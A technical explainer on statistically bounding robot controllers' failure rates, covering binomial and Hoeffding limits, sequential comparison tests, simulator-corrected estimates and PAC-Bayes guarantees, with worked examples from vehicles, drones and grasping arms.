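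For $\delta=0.05$ the logarithm is almost exactly 3, which gives the rule of thumb that $n$ trials without a failure put the failure rate below $3/n$. A single failure raises the limit by more than half:

| Independent trials | 95% upper limit, no failures | 95% upper limit, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
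| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5 per cent chance of error is that the controller fails more often than the limit indicates. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower limit on the success rate is 86.1 per cent if one-sided and 83.2 per cent if two-sided. A test report should state which kind of limit it uses.

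Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a controller succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time takes 2,995 trials without a failure. The controller must be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. Planning to allow one failure raises the number of trials to about 4,700. In driving, serious crashes occur on far fewer than one trip in a thousand, so the same calculation requires very long test distances.

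An assessor can compute a useful limit even when some trials fail. The obstacle-avoiding vehicle that collided in 150 of 1,000 fresh fields has an upper limit of about 17 per cent on its failure rate. Vincent and colleagues tested a robot trained to pour ice from a red cup, with other objects added to the table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when none of the added objects was red, which gave a lower limit of 64.1 per cent on its success rate. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in only 4 of 50. If the operator requires a 60 per cent success rate, the first result meets the requirement, but only for tables without other red objects.

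Their limit is slightly tighter on average than the Clopper–Pearson limit, because they add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before computing it. For 38 successes in 50 runs, the limit can fall between about 64 and 66 per cent. The assessor must draw the random number only once, because redrawing until the limit looks good would invalidate the guarantee.

Ninety-five per cent confidence means that if the procedure were repeated many times, at most one limit in 20 would be wrong. To check this, Vincent and colleagues changed colours in five simulated tasks, estimated the true success rates from 1,000 runs, and computed 100 limits per task from 40 runs each. In each task, between 90 and 97 of the 100 limits held, about as expected from a check of that size. The raw success rate from 40 runs was higher than the true rate about half the time.

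### Graded costs

A collision at walking pace is not as bad as one at full speed, and an insulin controller may keep a patient's glucose too low for five minutes or for an hour. Costs between 0 and 1 can express such differences, but their average does not follow a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality covers any independent costs in that range:

$$\Pr\big(R-\hat R\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

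To derive it, take any $s>0$. Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(R-\hat R\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-s\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(R-\hat R)}\big].$$

Because the runs are independent, the expectation is a product of $n$ factors, one for each run. Each factor is at most $e^{s^2/(8n^2)}$, because one run's cost can only vary over a range of length 1. The whole expression is therefore at most $e^{s^2/(8n)-s\varepsilon}$, which is smallest at $s=4n\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

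$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 17.3 percentage points after 50 runs and 12.2 after 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

This generality makes the limit looser when failures are rare. For 3,000 collision-free runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 2.2 per cent, while the binomial limit is 0.1 per cent. Reaching 0.1 per cent with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 million collision-free runs. The assessor should use the binomial bound whenever the cost is either 0 or 1. For graded costs, newer methods based on betting can give tighter limits than Hoeffding's inequality when the costs vary little.

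An average score can also hide a few very bad runs. Vincent and colleagues recommend bounding the entire distribution of scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result, does this with the same margin as Hoeffding's. If 2 of 50 patients (4 per cent) spent over an hour with low glucose, the upper limit on the true share is 21.3 per cent. Similar limits apply to half an hour, two hours and every other threshold, and the probability that any of them is wrong is at most 5 per cent.

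### Comparing two controllers

Developers often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. This takes more trials than it might seem, because both success rates are uncertain. To detect a difference between rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ with 80 per cent probability (the test's power), while allowing a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, the usual approximation for the number of trials per controller is

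$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of the two rates. For 60 and 70 per cent it gives about 356 trials each, the figure that Gao and colleagues report. For 60 and 80 per cent it gives about 82.

Robotics papers rarely include that many trials. Abuelsamen found that the most common number of real trials per condition was ten, and that 19 of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments did not state the number. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, notes that when the success rate is near 50 per cent, ten runs leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 runs per task for claims about single tasks or differences below ten points.

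Running both controllers on the same cases can reduce the number of trials needed. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one controller succeeds and the other fails, so cases that are easy or impossible for both don't add noise. If the better controller alone succeeds in 25 per cent of pairs and the worse one alone in 5 per cent, 57 pairs are enough to detect the 20-point difference. Abuelsamen assumes this total disagreement rate of 30 per cent, so an assessor should first estimate the rate from a pilot test.

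A controller can be clearly better than its predecessor and still fail half the time, so a comparison is little evidence that either version is fit for use. Vincent and colleagues instead compute a lower limit for the new controller's success rate and an upper limit for the old one's, each at 97.5 per cent confidence. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the assessor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the new controller is better, and also has an absolute limit on each success rate.

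### Why looking early breaks the bound

The binomial limit assumes that the assessor chose $n$ in advance. Suppose an operator requires a failure rate below 10 per cent. The limit falls below 10 per cent after 29 runs with no failures, 46 with one, 61 with two or 76 with three. If the assessor commits to one of these totals, a controller that fails 10 per cent of the time passes with probability below 5 per cent.

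Now suppose the assessor checks the result after 29 runs and, if the controller has not passed, continues to 46, then 61, then 76. The chances that this controller passes at the four checks are 4.7, 2.5, 1.8 and 1.3 per cent, or 10.3 per cent in total. The assessor still reports 95 per cent confidence, but the chance of wrongly passing the controller has doubled. An assessor willing to continue indefinitely would eventually pass it.

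The simplest remedy is to plan the looks and divide $\delta$ between them. With four looks at 1.25 per cent each, a controller with no failures needs at least 42 runs to pass, instead of 29. Sequential tests also allow a decision after every trial while keeping the total error below a chosen level.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, called STEP, for comparing two controllers by success or failure. The evaluator chooses the maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted error evenly over them. For each trial, it calculates in advance which pairs of success counts are convincing enough to stop. Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed sample, exceeded the permitted error rate when the researchers repeated it after every trial.

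When a two-armed robot folded a towel, one controller succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 runs and a version with more training succeeded in 92 per cent. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 runs of each controller, depending on the maximum number of runs chosen. Smaller differences still need large samples. With success rates of 59 per cent in one set of conditions and 68 per cent in another, the test was still undecided after 100 runs in each. The towel experiment used only five starting positions, ten times each, so its result applies to those positions and not to towels placed anywhere on the table.

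### Sequential comparison with graded scores

Success or failure is a coarse measure, because a robot that completes nine-tenths of a task scores the same as one that never moves. In March 2026, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, a sequential test for any score between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets that the new controller will outscore the old one. The bettor starts with one unit of money, $X_0=1$, and after each pair of runs

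$$X_{n}=X_{n-1}\big(1+\xi_n(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big),$$

where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old controllers' scores and $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The evaluator can choose $\xi_n$ from earlier results but must fix it before seeing the next pair.

If the new controller is no better, the bettor's expected wealth never rises above one unit. The probability of reaching 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20, since otherwise a bettor who stopped there would have expected wealth above one. So when the wealth reaches 20, the evaluator can declare the new controller better with an error probability of at most 5 per cent, however often the results have been checked. If the new controller leads by 0.4 in every pair and the bet is 0.5, wealth grows by a fifth with each pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

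The researchers applied N-SCORE to existing records of ten tasks. On each task, they compared a pretrained controller with one trained only for that task, using scores that gave partial credit for completed stages. The table shows how many runs per controller each test needed to reach a decision. A dash means the test did not reach a decision within the available runs.

| Task | Available runs | Success or failure (STEP) | Partial credit (N-SCORE) |
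|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit, simulated | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Separate fruit, simulated | 200 | 77 | 18 |
| Dump vegetables, simulated | 200 | 154 | 38 |
| Put container, simulated | 200 | 169 | 33 |
| Turn upside down, simulated | 200 | – | – |
| Set up breakfast, real | 50 | 15 | 12 |
| Clear counter, real | 50 | 23 | 16 |
| Cut apple, real | 50 | – | 29 |
| Clean litter, real | 50 | – | 36 |
| Bike rotor, real | 50 | – | – |

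Scoring with partial credit reduced the simulated runs from 2,000 to 598 and the real runs from 500 to 286, counting undecided tasks at their full number of runs. STEP would have used 1,280 simulated and 376 real runs with success or failure alone, so much of the saving comes from partial credit. An older betting method that also used partial credit did about as well, needing 604 simulated and 260 real runs.

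Partial credit can also rank a controller that never finishes a task above one that often does. A controller that completes 90 per cent of every task scores 0.9 on average, while one that finishes 60 per cent of tasks and freezes at the start of the rest scores 0.6. Developers can use partial credit to choose between versions early on, but the bound for deployment needs to be based on a measure that reflects the harm failures would cause in use.

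### Adding simulated runs without trusting the simulator

Simulated runs are cheap, but their failure rate can be completely wrong. Abuelsamen cites a controller that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, showed how to use such a simulator without assuming that it is accurate. The assessor runs $n$ randomly chosen cases both in reality and in simulation, then simulates another $N$ cases. If $Y_i$ is the real cost of case $i$ and $f_i$ its simulated cost, the simplest version of the estimate is

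$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The second term is the paired correction. Suppose 18 of 60 real runs fail, but only 12 of their simulated copies do. The simulated failure rate is then ten percentage points lower than the real one. If 22 per cent of another 2,000 simulated cases fail, adding those ten points gives a corrected estimate of 32 per cent. The simulator's average error cancels out because the correction subtracts the same expected simulated failure rate that the first term adds. Badithela and colleagues then compute an interval that is valid for any finite number of runs.

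The uncertainty that remains depends on how well the simulator predicts individual cases. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}.$$

More simulation reduces only the first term. Using the real runs alone gives a variance of $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$, so simulation helps only if $Y-f$ varies less than $Y$. When real and simulated costs vary equally, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. A simulator is useless here if it gets the overall failure rate right but predicts failures in the wrong runs. A constant error does not change the variance of $Y-f$, so a simulator that is always ten points too optimistic can still be very useful.

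The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They evaluated a controller trained only to pick up a tomato, averaged its scores over five placements of each object, and counted each object as one sample. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 more simulated ones, the average width of a 90 per cent interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. Simulation saved more than 25 per cent of the objects that real trials alone would have needed to reach that width. For the robot model π0, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20 per cent. When the researchers left out one difficult starting position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing.

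A saving of a quarter is modest, and the method requires the extra simulated cases to represent the same distribution as the real ones. In this experiment, the simulated cases came from a separate library of digital objects, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real set. The assessor should also finalize the simulator before the paired runs, since tuning it to reproduce those runs would make the correction look smaller and more certain than it is.

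Two 2026 papers extend the approach. *X4Val* uses simulated data that have no matching real trials, and *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng) combines simulation with betting so that testers can stop testing at any time.

### How a correct calculation can give a false guarantee

Reusing a test set is the easiest way to invalidate a bound, and the final report may show no sign of it. Suppose developers test 20 versions of a controller for 100 runs each, and every version has a true failure rate of 10 per cent. If the results are independent, there is a 38 per cent chance that the best version fails four times or fewer. The standard calculation would then put its failure rate below 9 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent. The calculation is valid only if the developers chose the version before the test, but they chose it afterwards, partly because it was lucky.

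For a fixed list of versions, the assessor can divide $\delta$ by the number of versions. With 20 versions and no failures, this only raises the limit from about $3/n$ to about $6/n$. The other solution is to choose a version on one set of cases and test it on another. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) combines the two: it tests its selected candidates on fresh scenarios, pairs each with a reference controller, and divides the permitted error among them. A candidate passes if the lower limit on its success rate is at most five points below the reference.

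Dividing $\delta$ does not help when developers change the controller in response to the failures, because the list of versions was not fixed in advance. The test cases then gradually become training data, even if nobody puts them in the training set. An assessor should keep the final cases away from the developers and ask how many times anyone has used them.

Hand-picked starting conditions cause a different error, because the calculation is then correct for a distribution that may never occur in use. Automatic testing can cause the same error unintentionally. Gao and colleagues point out that when a robot resets its own workspace, the reset controller determines where the next run starts. If it always returns a drawer to nearly the same position, hundreds of runs a day may cover very little of the intended use. Discarding failed runs because they involved a bad grasp or a camera glitch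 has a similar effect, unless the test plan excluded such runs in advance.

A bound on the failure rate does not carry over to a retrained controller. Retraining can fix the observed failures and create new ones elsewhere, so successes in earlier trials cannot count towards the new version's bound. Each release needs its own fresh test trials, unless its developers can compute a bound from the training data.

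## Bounding the failure rate from the training data

Setting cases aside for testing leaves fewer for training, which matters when each case is a physical object or a furnished room. Developers would therefore like a guarantee from the cases they trained on, but overfitting makes the binomial limit invalid for the training record. The network that collided in 2 of its 100 training fields would get a 95 per cent limit of about 6 per cent, although its true collision rate was about 15 per cent.

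If training only picks one controller from a fixed list, dividing $\delta$ by the length of the list repairs the calculation, as it does for a reused test set. With $L$ candidates and $N$ training cases, Hoeffding's margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln L+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For $\delta=0.01$ and 100 cases, the margin is 15.2 percentage points for one candidate and 20.6 for the best of 50. The extra 5.4 points account for choosing the candidate on the same data used to estimate its failure rate. This correction fails for a neural network, whose weights can take infinitely many values. It also ignores what the developers knew beforehand, since a candidate they expected to perform best widens the margin as much as one they added on a whim.

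### A penalty for moving away from the prior

PAC-Bayes theory deals with both problems. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high probability, the true risk exceeds the measured risk by no more than a stated margin. The theory applies to a randomised controller, which is a probability distribution $P$ over ordinary controllers. The machine draws one controller from $P$ at the start of each run and uses it until the run ends.

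Before seeing the training cases, the developers fix a distribution $P_0$, called the prior. Training then produces the distribution $P$, called the posterior. Despite the names, the prior doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, and training doesn't have to use Bayes' rule. The guarantee is valid for any prior fixed in advance, and a poor choice only makes it looser.

Majumdar and colleagues can apply the theory to control because they treat each environment as one input and the whole run in it, called a rollout, as one prediction. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the $N$ training environments are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

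$$R(P)\le \hat R_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $R(P)$ is the true risk averaged over controllers drawn from $P$, and $\hat R_S(P)$ is their average cost in the training environments. The KL divergence measures how far training moved the distribution. For a list of candidates with probabilities $p_j$ after training and $p_{0,j}$ before, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{p_{0,j}}.$$

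It is zero if training changes nothing, and infinite if $P$ includes a candidate the prior ruled out. The remaining logarithm accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample. The inequality holds for every $P$ at once, so developers can search for the best $P$ without invalidating the guarantee.

The proof shows why the prior must come first. For two failure rates $p$ and $q$, write

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\Vert q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

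Take a controller fixed in advance and let $\varphi=N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S\Vert R)$, which is large when its training cost misrepresents its true risk. The average of $e^{\varphi}$ over possible datasets is at most $2\sqrt N$, for $N$ of at least 8. Because the prior does not depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over controllers drawn from $P_0$. By Markov's inequality, that average is then below $2\sqrt N/\delta$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of datasets. The last ingredient is a standard inequality that holds for every $P$:

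$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\varphi]\le \mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{\varphi}\big].$$

Since kl is convex, these steps together give

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(P)\Vert R(P)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

The square-root version follows because $\mathrm{kl}(p\Vert q)$ is at least $2(p-q)^2$. If the developers had adjusted the prior after looking at the data, the averaging step would fail.

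Suppose there are 50 candidates, the prior gives each the same probability, and $\delta$ is 0.01. The KL divergence is largest when training puts all the probability on one candidate, and it then equals $\ln 50$, or 3.9. The penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.91+7.60}{200}}\approx0.24$$

for 100 environments and 0.08 for 1,000. Spreading the probability evenly over ten candidates lowers the first figure to 0.21, and leaving the prior untouched lowers it only to 0.19. For picking a single winner from a short list, dividing $\delta$ is therefore slightly better, with a margin of 0.206 instead of 0.24. PAC-Bayes is useful when training keeps several good candidates or when the list is infinite.

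The square-root version is also looser than necessary when failures are rare. If every candidate that $P$ can draw completes all 100 training runs, the kl version limits the true risk to 10.9 per cent, while the square-root version limits it to 24 per cent. With 1,000 such environments, the limits are 1.3 and 8 per cent respectively. Majumdar and colleagues minimise the square-root version during training because it is easier to optimise, then report the limit from the kl version.

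### From the formula to a controller

For the obstacle-avoiding vehicle, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the candidates, the prior and $\delta$.
2. Generate $N$ independent obstacle fields.
3. Run every candidate in every field and record the collisions.
4. Find the probabilities $P$ that minimise the training cost plus the penalty.
5. Use the kl inequality to compute the largest true risk compatible with the results.

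All 50 candidates give the most weight to rays pointing straight ahead and less to rays further to the side. They differ in how large the weights are and how quickly the weights decrease toward the sides. With 100 fields, step 3 takes 5,000 simulated runs at about a hundredth of a second each, or less than a minute. If the size of the penalty is fixed, step 4 is a convex problem, which has no false minima. Majumdar and colleagues solve it for 100 penalty sizes and keep the best answer.

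Step 3 requires developers to be able to run any candidate in each training environment, either in a simulator or on a machine that can safely fail. Recordings of an expert are not enough. The method also can't be run on real patients, because the same patient can't be treated 50 times from the same starting condition.

With a 99 per cent guarantee, the method gave these limits on the collision rate. The true rates are estimates from 100,000 fresh fields.

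| Training fields | Upper limit from training data | True collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Training on more fields hardly improved the controller, but it brought the limit much closer to the true collision rate. With 100 fields, the formula gives a limit of 17.8 per cent only if the collision rate in training was below 5 per cent. That is well below the true rate of 8.7 per cent, but the penalty in the formula was larger than the difference.

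The guarantee is weaker for an operator who installs only one of the candidates, because the limit applies to the average risk over draws from $P$. A candidate with probability $p_j$ can have a risk as high as the limit divided by $p_j$, so a rarely drawn candidate can be much worse than the average. With a limit of 12.1 per cent, a candidate drawn half the time could collide in up to 24.2 per cent of runs.

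For controllers with continuous weights, Majumdar and colleagues use a normal distribution for each weight. Training adjusts its mean and spread. If the spread stays at its prior value, with variance $s$, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)=\frac{\lVert\mu-\mu_0\rVert^2}{2s},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ are the mean weights before and after training. Moving a weight by one standard deviation therefore adds 0.5. A collision score of 0 or 1 gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so training used the smallest distance to an obstacle instead. The final bound still concerned actual collisions.

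The vehicle's steering is symmetric between left and right, so the controller had only ten free weights. With 100 training fields, the guaranteed upper limit on its collision rate was 22.4 per cent, and the true rate was 7.5 per cent. This controller collided less often than the best mixture of 50 candidates but had a looser guarantee, so a tighter guarantee is not evidence that a controller is better.

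### A drone and a grasping arm

The researchers also trained a 75-gram drone in 1,000 simulated environments, using 100 candidate sets of weights. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6 per cent, where success meant flying for five seconds at 2 metres per second without a collision and then landing safely. In a netted hall, the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

The 18 successes in 20 trials agree with the guarantee but add little to it. Taken alone, they show only that the success rate is at least about 72 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee covers new environments from the simulator's generator, but not the difference between the simulator and the hall. The drone also carried no obstacle sensor. Cameras around the hall tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

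In a simulated grasping task, a neural network chose where and at what angle an arm should close its gripper. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6 per cent, and the arm lifted 82.0 per cent of 1,000 new objects. Part of the gap arises because the guarantee requires an average over infinitely many controllers, which cannot be computed exactly. The researchers instead estimated the failure rate on the training objects from 1,000 randomly drawn controllers and allowed for sampling error. At a failure rate near 18 per cent, this allowance adds about five percentage points to the bound on the failure rate, though more computing would shrink it.

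The penalty also improved the controller. The same network, trained without it, succeeded with about 78 per cent of new objects.

### Letting demonstrations set the prior

A uniform prior contains no expert knowledge. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) train a network on expert demonstrations to choose actions based on the observation and a short list of random numbers. Different numbers produce different ways of doing the task, such as gripping a mug at different points on the rim. They then freeze the network and use the distribution of the random numbers as the prior. Finally, they adjust that distribution in fresh environments to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound.

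The KL divergence then covers only five or ten numbers, however many weights the network has. The demonstrations can come from a different distribution, because the guarantee depends only on the second-stage environments. Poor demonstrations would give a poor prior and a looser bound, but the bound would still be valid.

In the mug task, collecting 300 demonstrated grasps took about an hour. The imitated controller succeeded in 83.3 per cent of new simulated cases. After adjustment in 500 environments, its guaranteed success rate was 93.0 per cent and its actual rate was 98.4 per cent. A real arm using the adjusted controller lifted 74 of 75 mugs over three sets of trials. In a simulated home, the success rate of a mobile robot that had to pass a table and a chair rose from 65.4 to 79.9 per cent, with a guaranteed rate of 74.1 per cent.

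Pushing boxes to a target was harder to transfer to the real arm. In the easier version, the guaranteed figure was 88.8 per cent and the simulated result was 93.7. On the real arm, three sets of 15 boxes gave 80.0, 86.7 and 93.3 per cent, so two of the three fell below the guarantee. In total, 39 of the 45 trials succeeded, about one fewer than a rate of 88.8 per cent would predict. This difference is too small to show that the simulation was misleading, though Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics affected the real results. The guaranteed figure is also not strictly a success rate, because the cost in simulation was graded by the box's final distance from the target.

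### Controllers that stay stable whatever training does

A limit on average cost still allows rare runs in which errors grow without bound. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, rule out such growth through the controller's design. They assume an exact model of a machine that is already stable, by itself or with a simple base controller. At each step, the learned controller calculates the outside disturbance by subtracting the state the model predicted from the state it observes. A stable network then converts past disturbances into a command. The closed loop remains stable for every setting of the network's weights, so training cannot produce an unstable controller.

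The stability argument requires an exact model. If the model is wrong, the computed disturbance depends partly on the controller's own commands, and the argument no longer applies. Stability also doesn't prevent collisions. In the main experiment, two robots had to pass through a narrow valley, and they collided under the base controller even though it was stable.

The guarantee differs from the earlier one in a way that suits deployment. It covers the single controller drawn from $P$ and installed, with a probability taken over both the data and that draw. For costs between 0 and 1,

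$$R(\theta)\le\hat R_S(\theta)+\frac1\lambda\left(\ln\frac{P(\theta)}{P_0(\theta)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)+\frac{\lambda}{8N},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the drawn controller's weights and $\lambda$ is a positive number fixed in advance. The ratio shows how much more likely training has made this controller. With the recommended $\lambda=\sqrt{8N\ln(1/\delta)}$, the terms other than the ratio add up to exactly Hoeffding's margin. For 32 training cases and $\delta=0.1$, that margin is 19 percentage points, and a controller that training made 100 times more likely costs another 19.

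The average of this bound is smallest for the distribution obtained by multiplying each controller's prior probability by $e^{-\lambda\hat R_S(\theta)}$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. In the same example, $\lambda$ is about 24, so if two controllers have equal prior probability and one has a training cost 0.1 lower, that one becomes about eleven times as probable as the other. Sampling from this distribution is hard when the controller is a network, and Boroujeni and colleagues use approximations.

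The controllers had about 900 weights and were trained on only 32 starting conditions. Those trained the ordinary way collided in about 5 per cent of 500 new runs. The PAC-Bayes versions had collision rates between 0.65 and 0.91 per cent, with slightly higher training costs. For one of the two network types, the ordinary method's collision rate varied so much between repetitions that its confidence interval included zero. The improvement was clear for the other type.

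The numerical guarantee was much weaker than these results. With a prior chosen without data, the bound on the cost exceeded 1 for up to 128 training cases, which made it uninformative because the cost could never exceed 1. Using part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound brought every bound below 1, even with four cases in total. The cost combined tracking error, effort and collision penalties, compressed into the range from 0 to 1 by a function that levels off, so a bound on it is not a bound on the collision rate.

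### Unbounded costs and dependent data

Compressing a cost hides how bad the worst outcomes are. The function Boroujeni and colleagues use turns costs of 3 and 30 times the reference value into 0.995 and 1.000. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the original quadratic cost, which adds up squared deviations and squared commands and has no upper limit. The paper's setting resembles a production line whose machines obey linear equations with slightly different, unknown coefficients.

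This requires other assumptions. The developers must know a range for every coefficient, and large random disturbances must be rare, in a precise sense that normally distributed noise satisfies. The bound has a term in which the KL divergence is divided by a number $\lambda$, and the theorem caps $\lambda$ at a value that can shrink exponentially with the length of the run. If the worst allowed machine could multiply a deviation by 1.1 per step, a 50-step run would lower the cap by a factor of about 14,000. The cap does not depend on the number of trajectories, so under the theorem as stated, more data do not remove this term. In simulations, the learned controllers had costs comparable to those of an optimal controller that knew the true equations. These results help evaluate the learning method but do not show how tight the bound is.

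Scoring whole runs handles the dependence between successive steps, but Majumdar and colleagues still need to run each candidate controller in the training environments. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026, *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*) use runs produced by another controller to bound a controller's expected return, which is the total reward with later rewards counting for less. They weight each recorded run by the probability of its actions under the controller being evaluated, divided by their probability under the controller that produced the run.

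These weights can become very large. If the new controller were 10 per cent more likely to choose each of 100 recorded actions, the run would get a weight of almost 14,000. The researchers therefore cap the weights, and they prove that when rewards are non-negative, capping can only make the bound more pessimistic.

The method assumes bounded rewards and a finite mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the state hardly depends on where the run began. A robot that can get permanently stuck in either of two corners has no finite mixing time, because the corner it ends up in can depend on where it started. For other machines, developers have to justify the mixing time they assume. Zitouni and colleagues report that earlier bounds for reinforcement learning were vacuous when rewards far in the future mattered, and that theirs are informative for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used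 algorithm. Their result limits how low the average return can be, which limits failures only if the reward is designed to count them.

### A bound on training loss

The newest application is to diffusion policies. These controllers are usually trained by adding noise to an expert's actions and having a network learn to predict that noise. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) adds a PAC-Bayes penalty to this training. The bound is on the squared error of the noise prediction, not on the robot's failure rate.

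The distinction matters in their own results. The next table compares the new method with ordinary training on the same 140 demonstrations.

| Task | Noise-prediction error, ordinary | Noise-prediction error, PAC-DP | Success, ordinary | Success, PAC-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.184 | 0.060 | 86.1% | 93.7% |
| Hang a tool | 0.065 | 0.013 | 40.1% | 73.8% |
| Fit a square nut | 0.093 | 0.038 | 92.0% | 90.0% |
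| Two-armed transport | 0.062 | 0.022 | 76.1% | 70.1% |

The prediction error fell by more than half on every task, but the success rate fell on two of them. Yeganegi and colleagues explain that their objective limits the error in predicting noise, which does not necessarily improve the success rate in proportion.

The published controllers do not have that guarantee either. During training, the researchers multiplied the KL divergence by a factor between one millionth and one ten-thousandth, because larger factors kept the network too close to its prior. With this scaling, the quantity they minimised is no longer an upper bound, and they report no numerical bound. In addition, the theorem applies to weights drawn at random, but the controllers run with the average weights.

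The method may still be a good way to train. It helped most when there were few demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, it raised success on the block-pushing task from 48.1 to 54.9 per cent, after a search over settings. All 200 executions on a real arm succeeded, but they used only 20 generated trajectories, each run ten times. Twenty independent successes bound the failure rate below 13.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, for that mixture of four tasks.

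### Why bounds for large networks are often vacuous

Critics object that such bounds are useless for networks of realistic size, and simple arithmetic supports them. If training moves each of a million weights by one standard deviation of the prior, the KL divergence is 500,000. With 1,000 environments, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{500{,}000}{2{,}000}}\approx16,$$

on a scale where the worst possible cost is 1. The developers would need more than 250,000 environments before the penalty even fell below 1. A wider prior makes each movement cheaper, but the random weights then vary more, and the controller may stop working.

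Large networks can still have informative bounds. Ren and colleagues note that Dziugaite and Roy computed such bounds in 2017 for classifiers with many more weights than training examples. In control, developers have mostly succeeded by randomising a small part of the system. For the grasping arm, Majumdar and colleagues used a large image network that others had trained on ordinary photographs, kept its weights fixed, and learned distributions only for the three layers after it. Ren and colleagues fixed all the weights and adjusted at most ten numbers.

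The same approach might work for a vision-language-action model with billions of weights, if its developers froze the model and tuned a few inputs in new environments. The bound would then cover the whole system. But those environments must not have influenced the frozen model, which could be hard to verify if it was trained on a vast collection of recordings.

The other main remedy is to build the prior from some of the data, but this is also where developers can most easily invalidate the guarantee by accident. If they tune the prior on environments that they later use to compute the bound, the KL divergence looks small but the guarantee is false. Developers can legitimately try several priors if they list them beforehand and divide $\delta$ among them. Dividing it equally among one hundred priors adds only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to the numerator. An assessor should ask for dated records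 of the prior, the list of environments used at each stage, and the exact cost that the bound limits.

### Comparison with a held-out test

Testing the finished controller on fresh cases needs no prior, no randomised weights and no access to the training method. It is also usually tighter. At 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's margin after 1,000 fresh trials is 0.048, while the square-root penalty for 1,000 training cases is 0.066 even when training has not moved the distribution at all. For success or failure, the fair comparison is between the kl version and the exact binomial limit. Applied to three of the simulated controllers, at 99 per cent confidence, they give:

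| Controller | Limit on failures from training cases | Limit on failures from fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 12.1% (1,000 fields) | 11.1% (1,000 fields) |
| Grasping varied objects | 29.4% (2,000 objects) | 21.0% (1,000 objects) |
| Grasping mugs | 7.0% (500 cases) | 3.4% (500 cases) |

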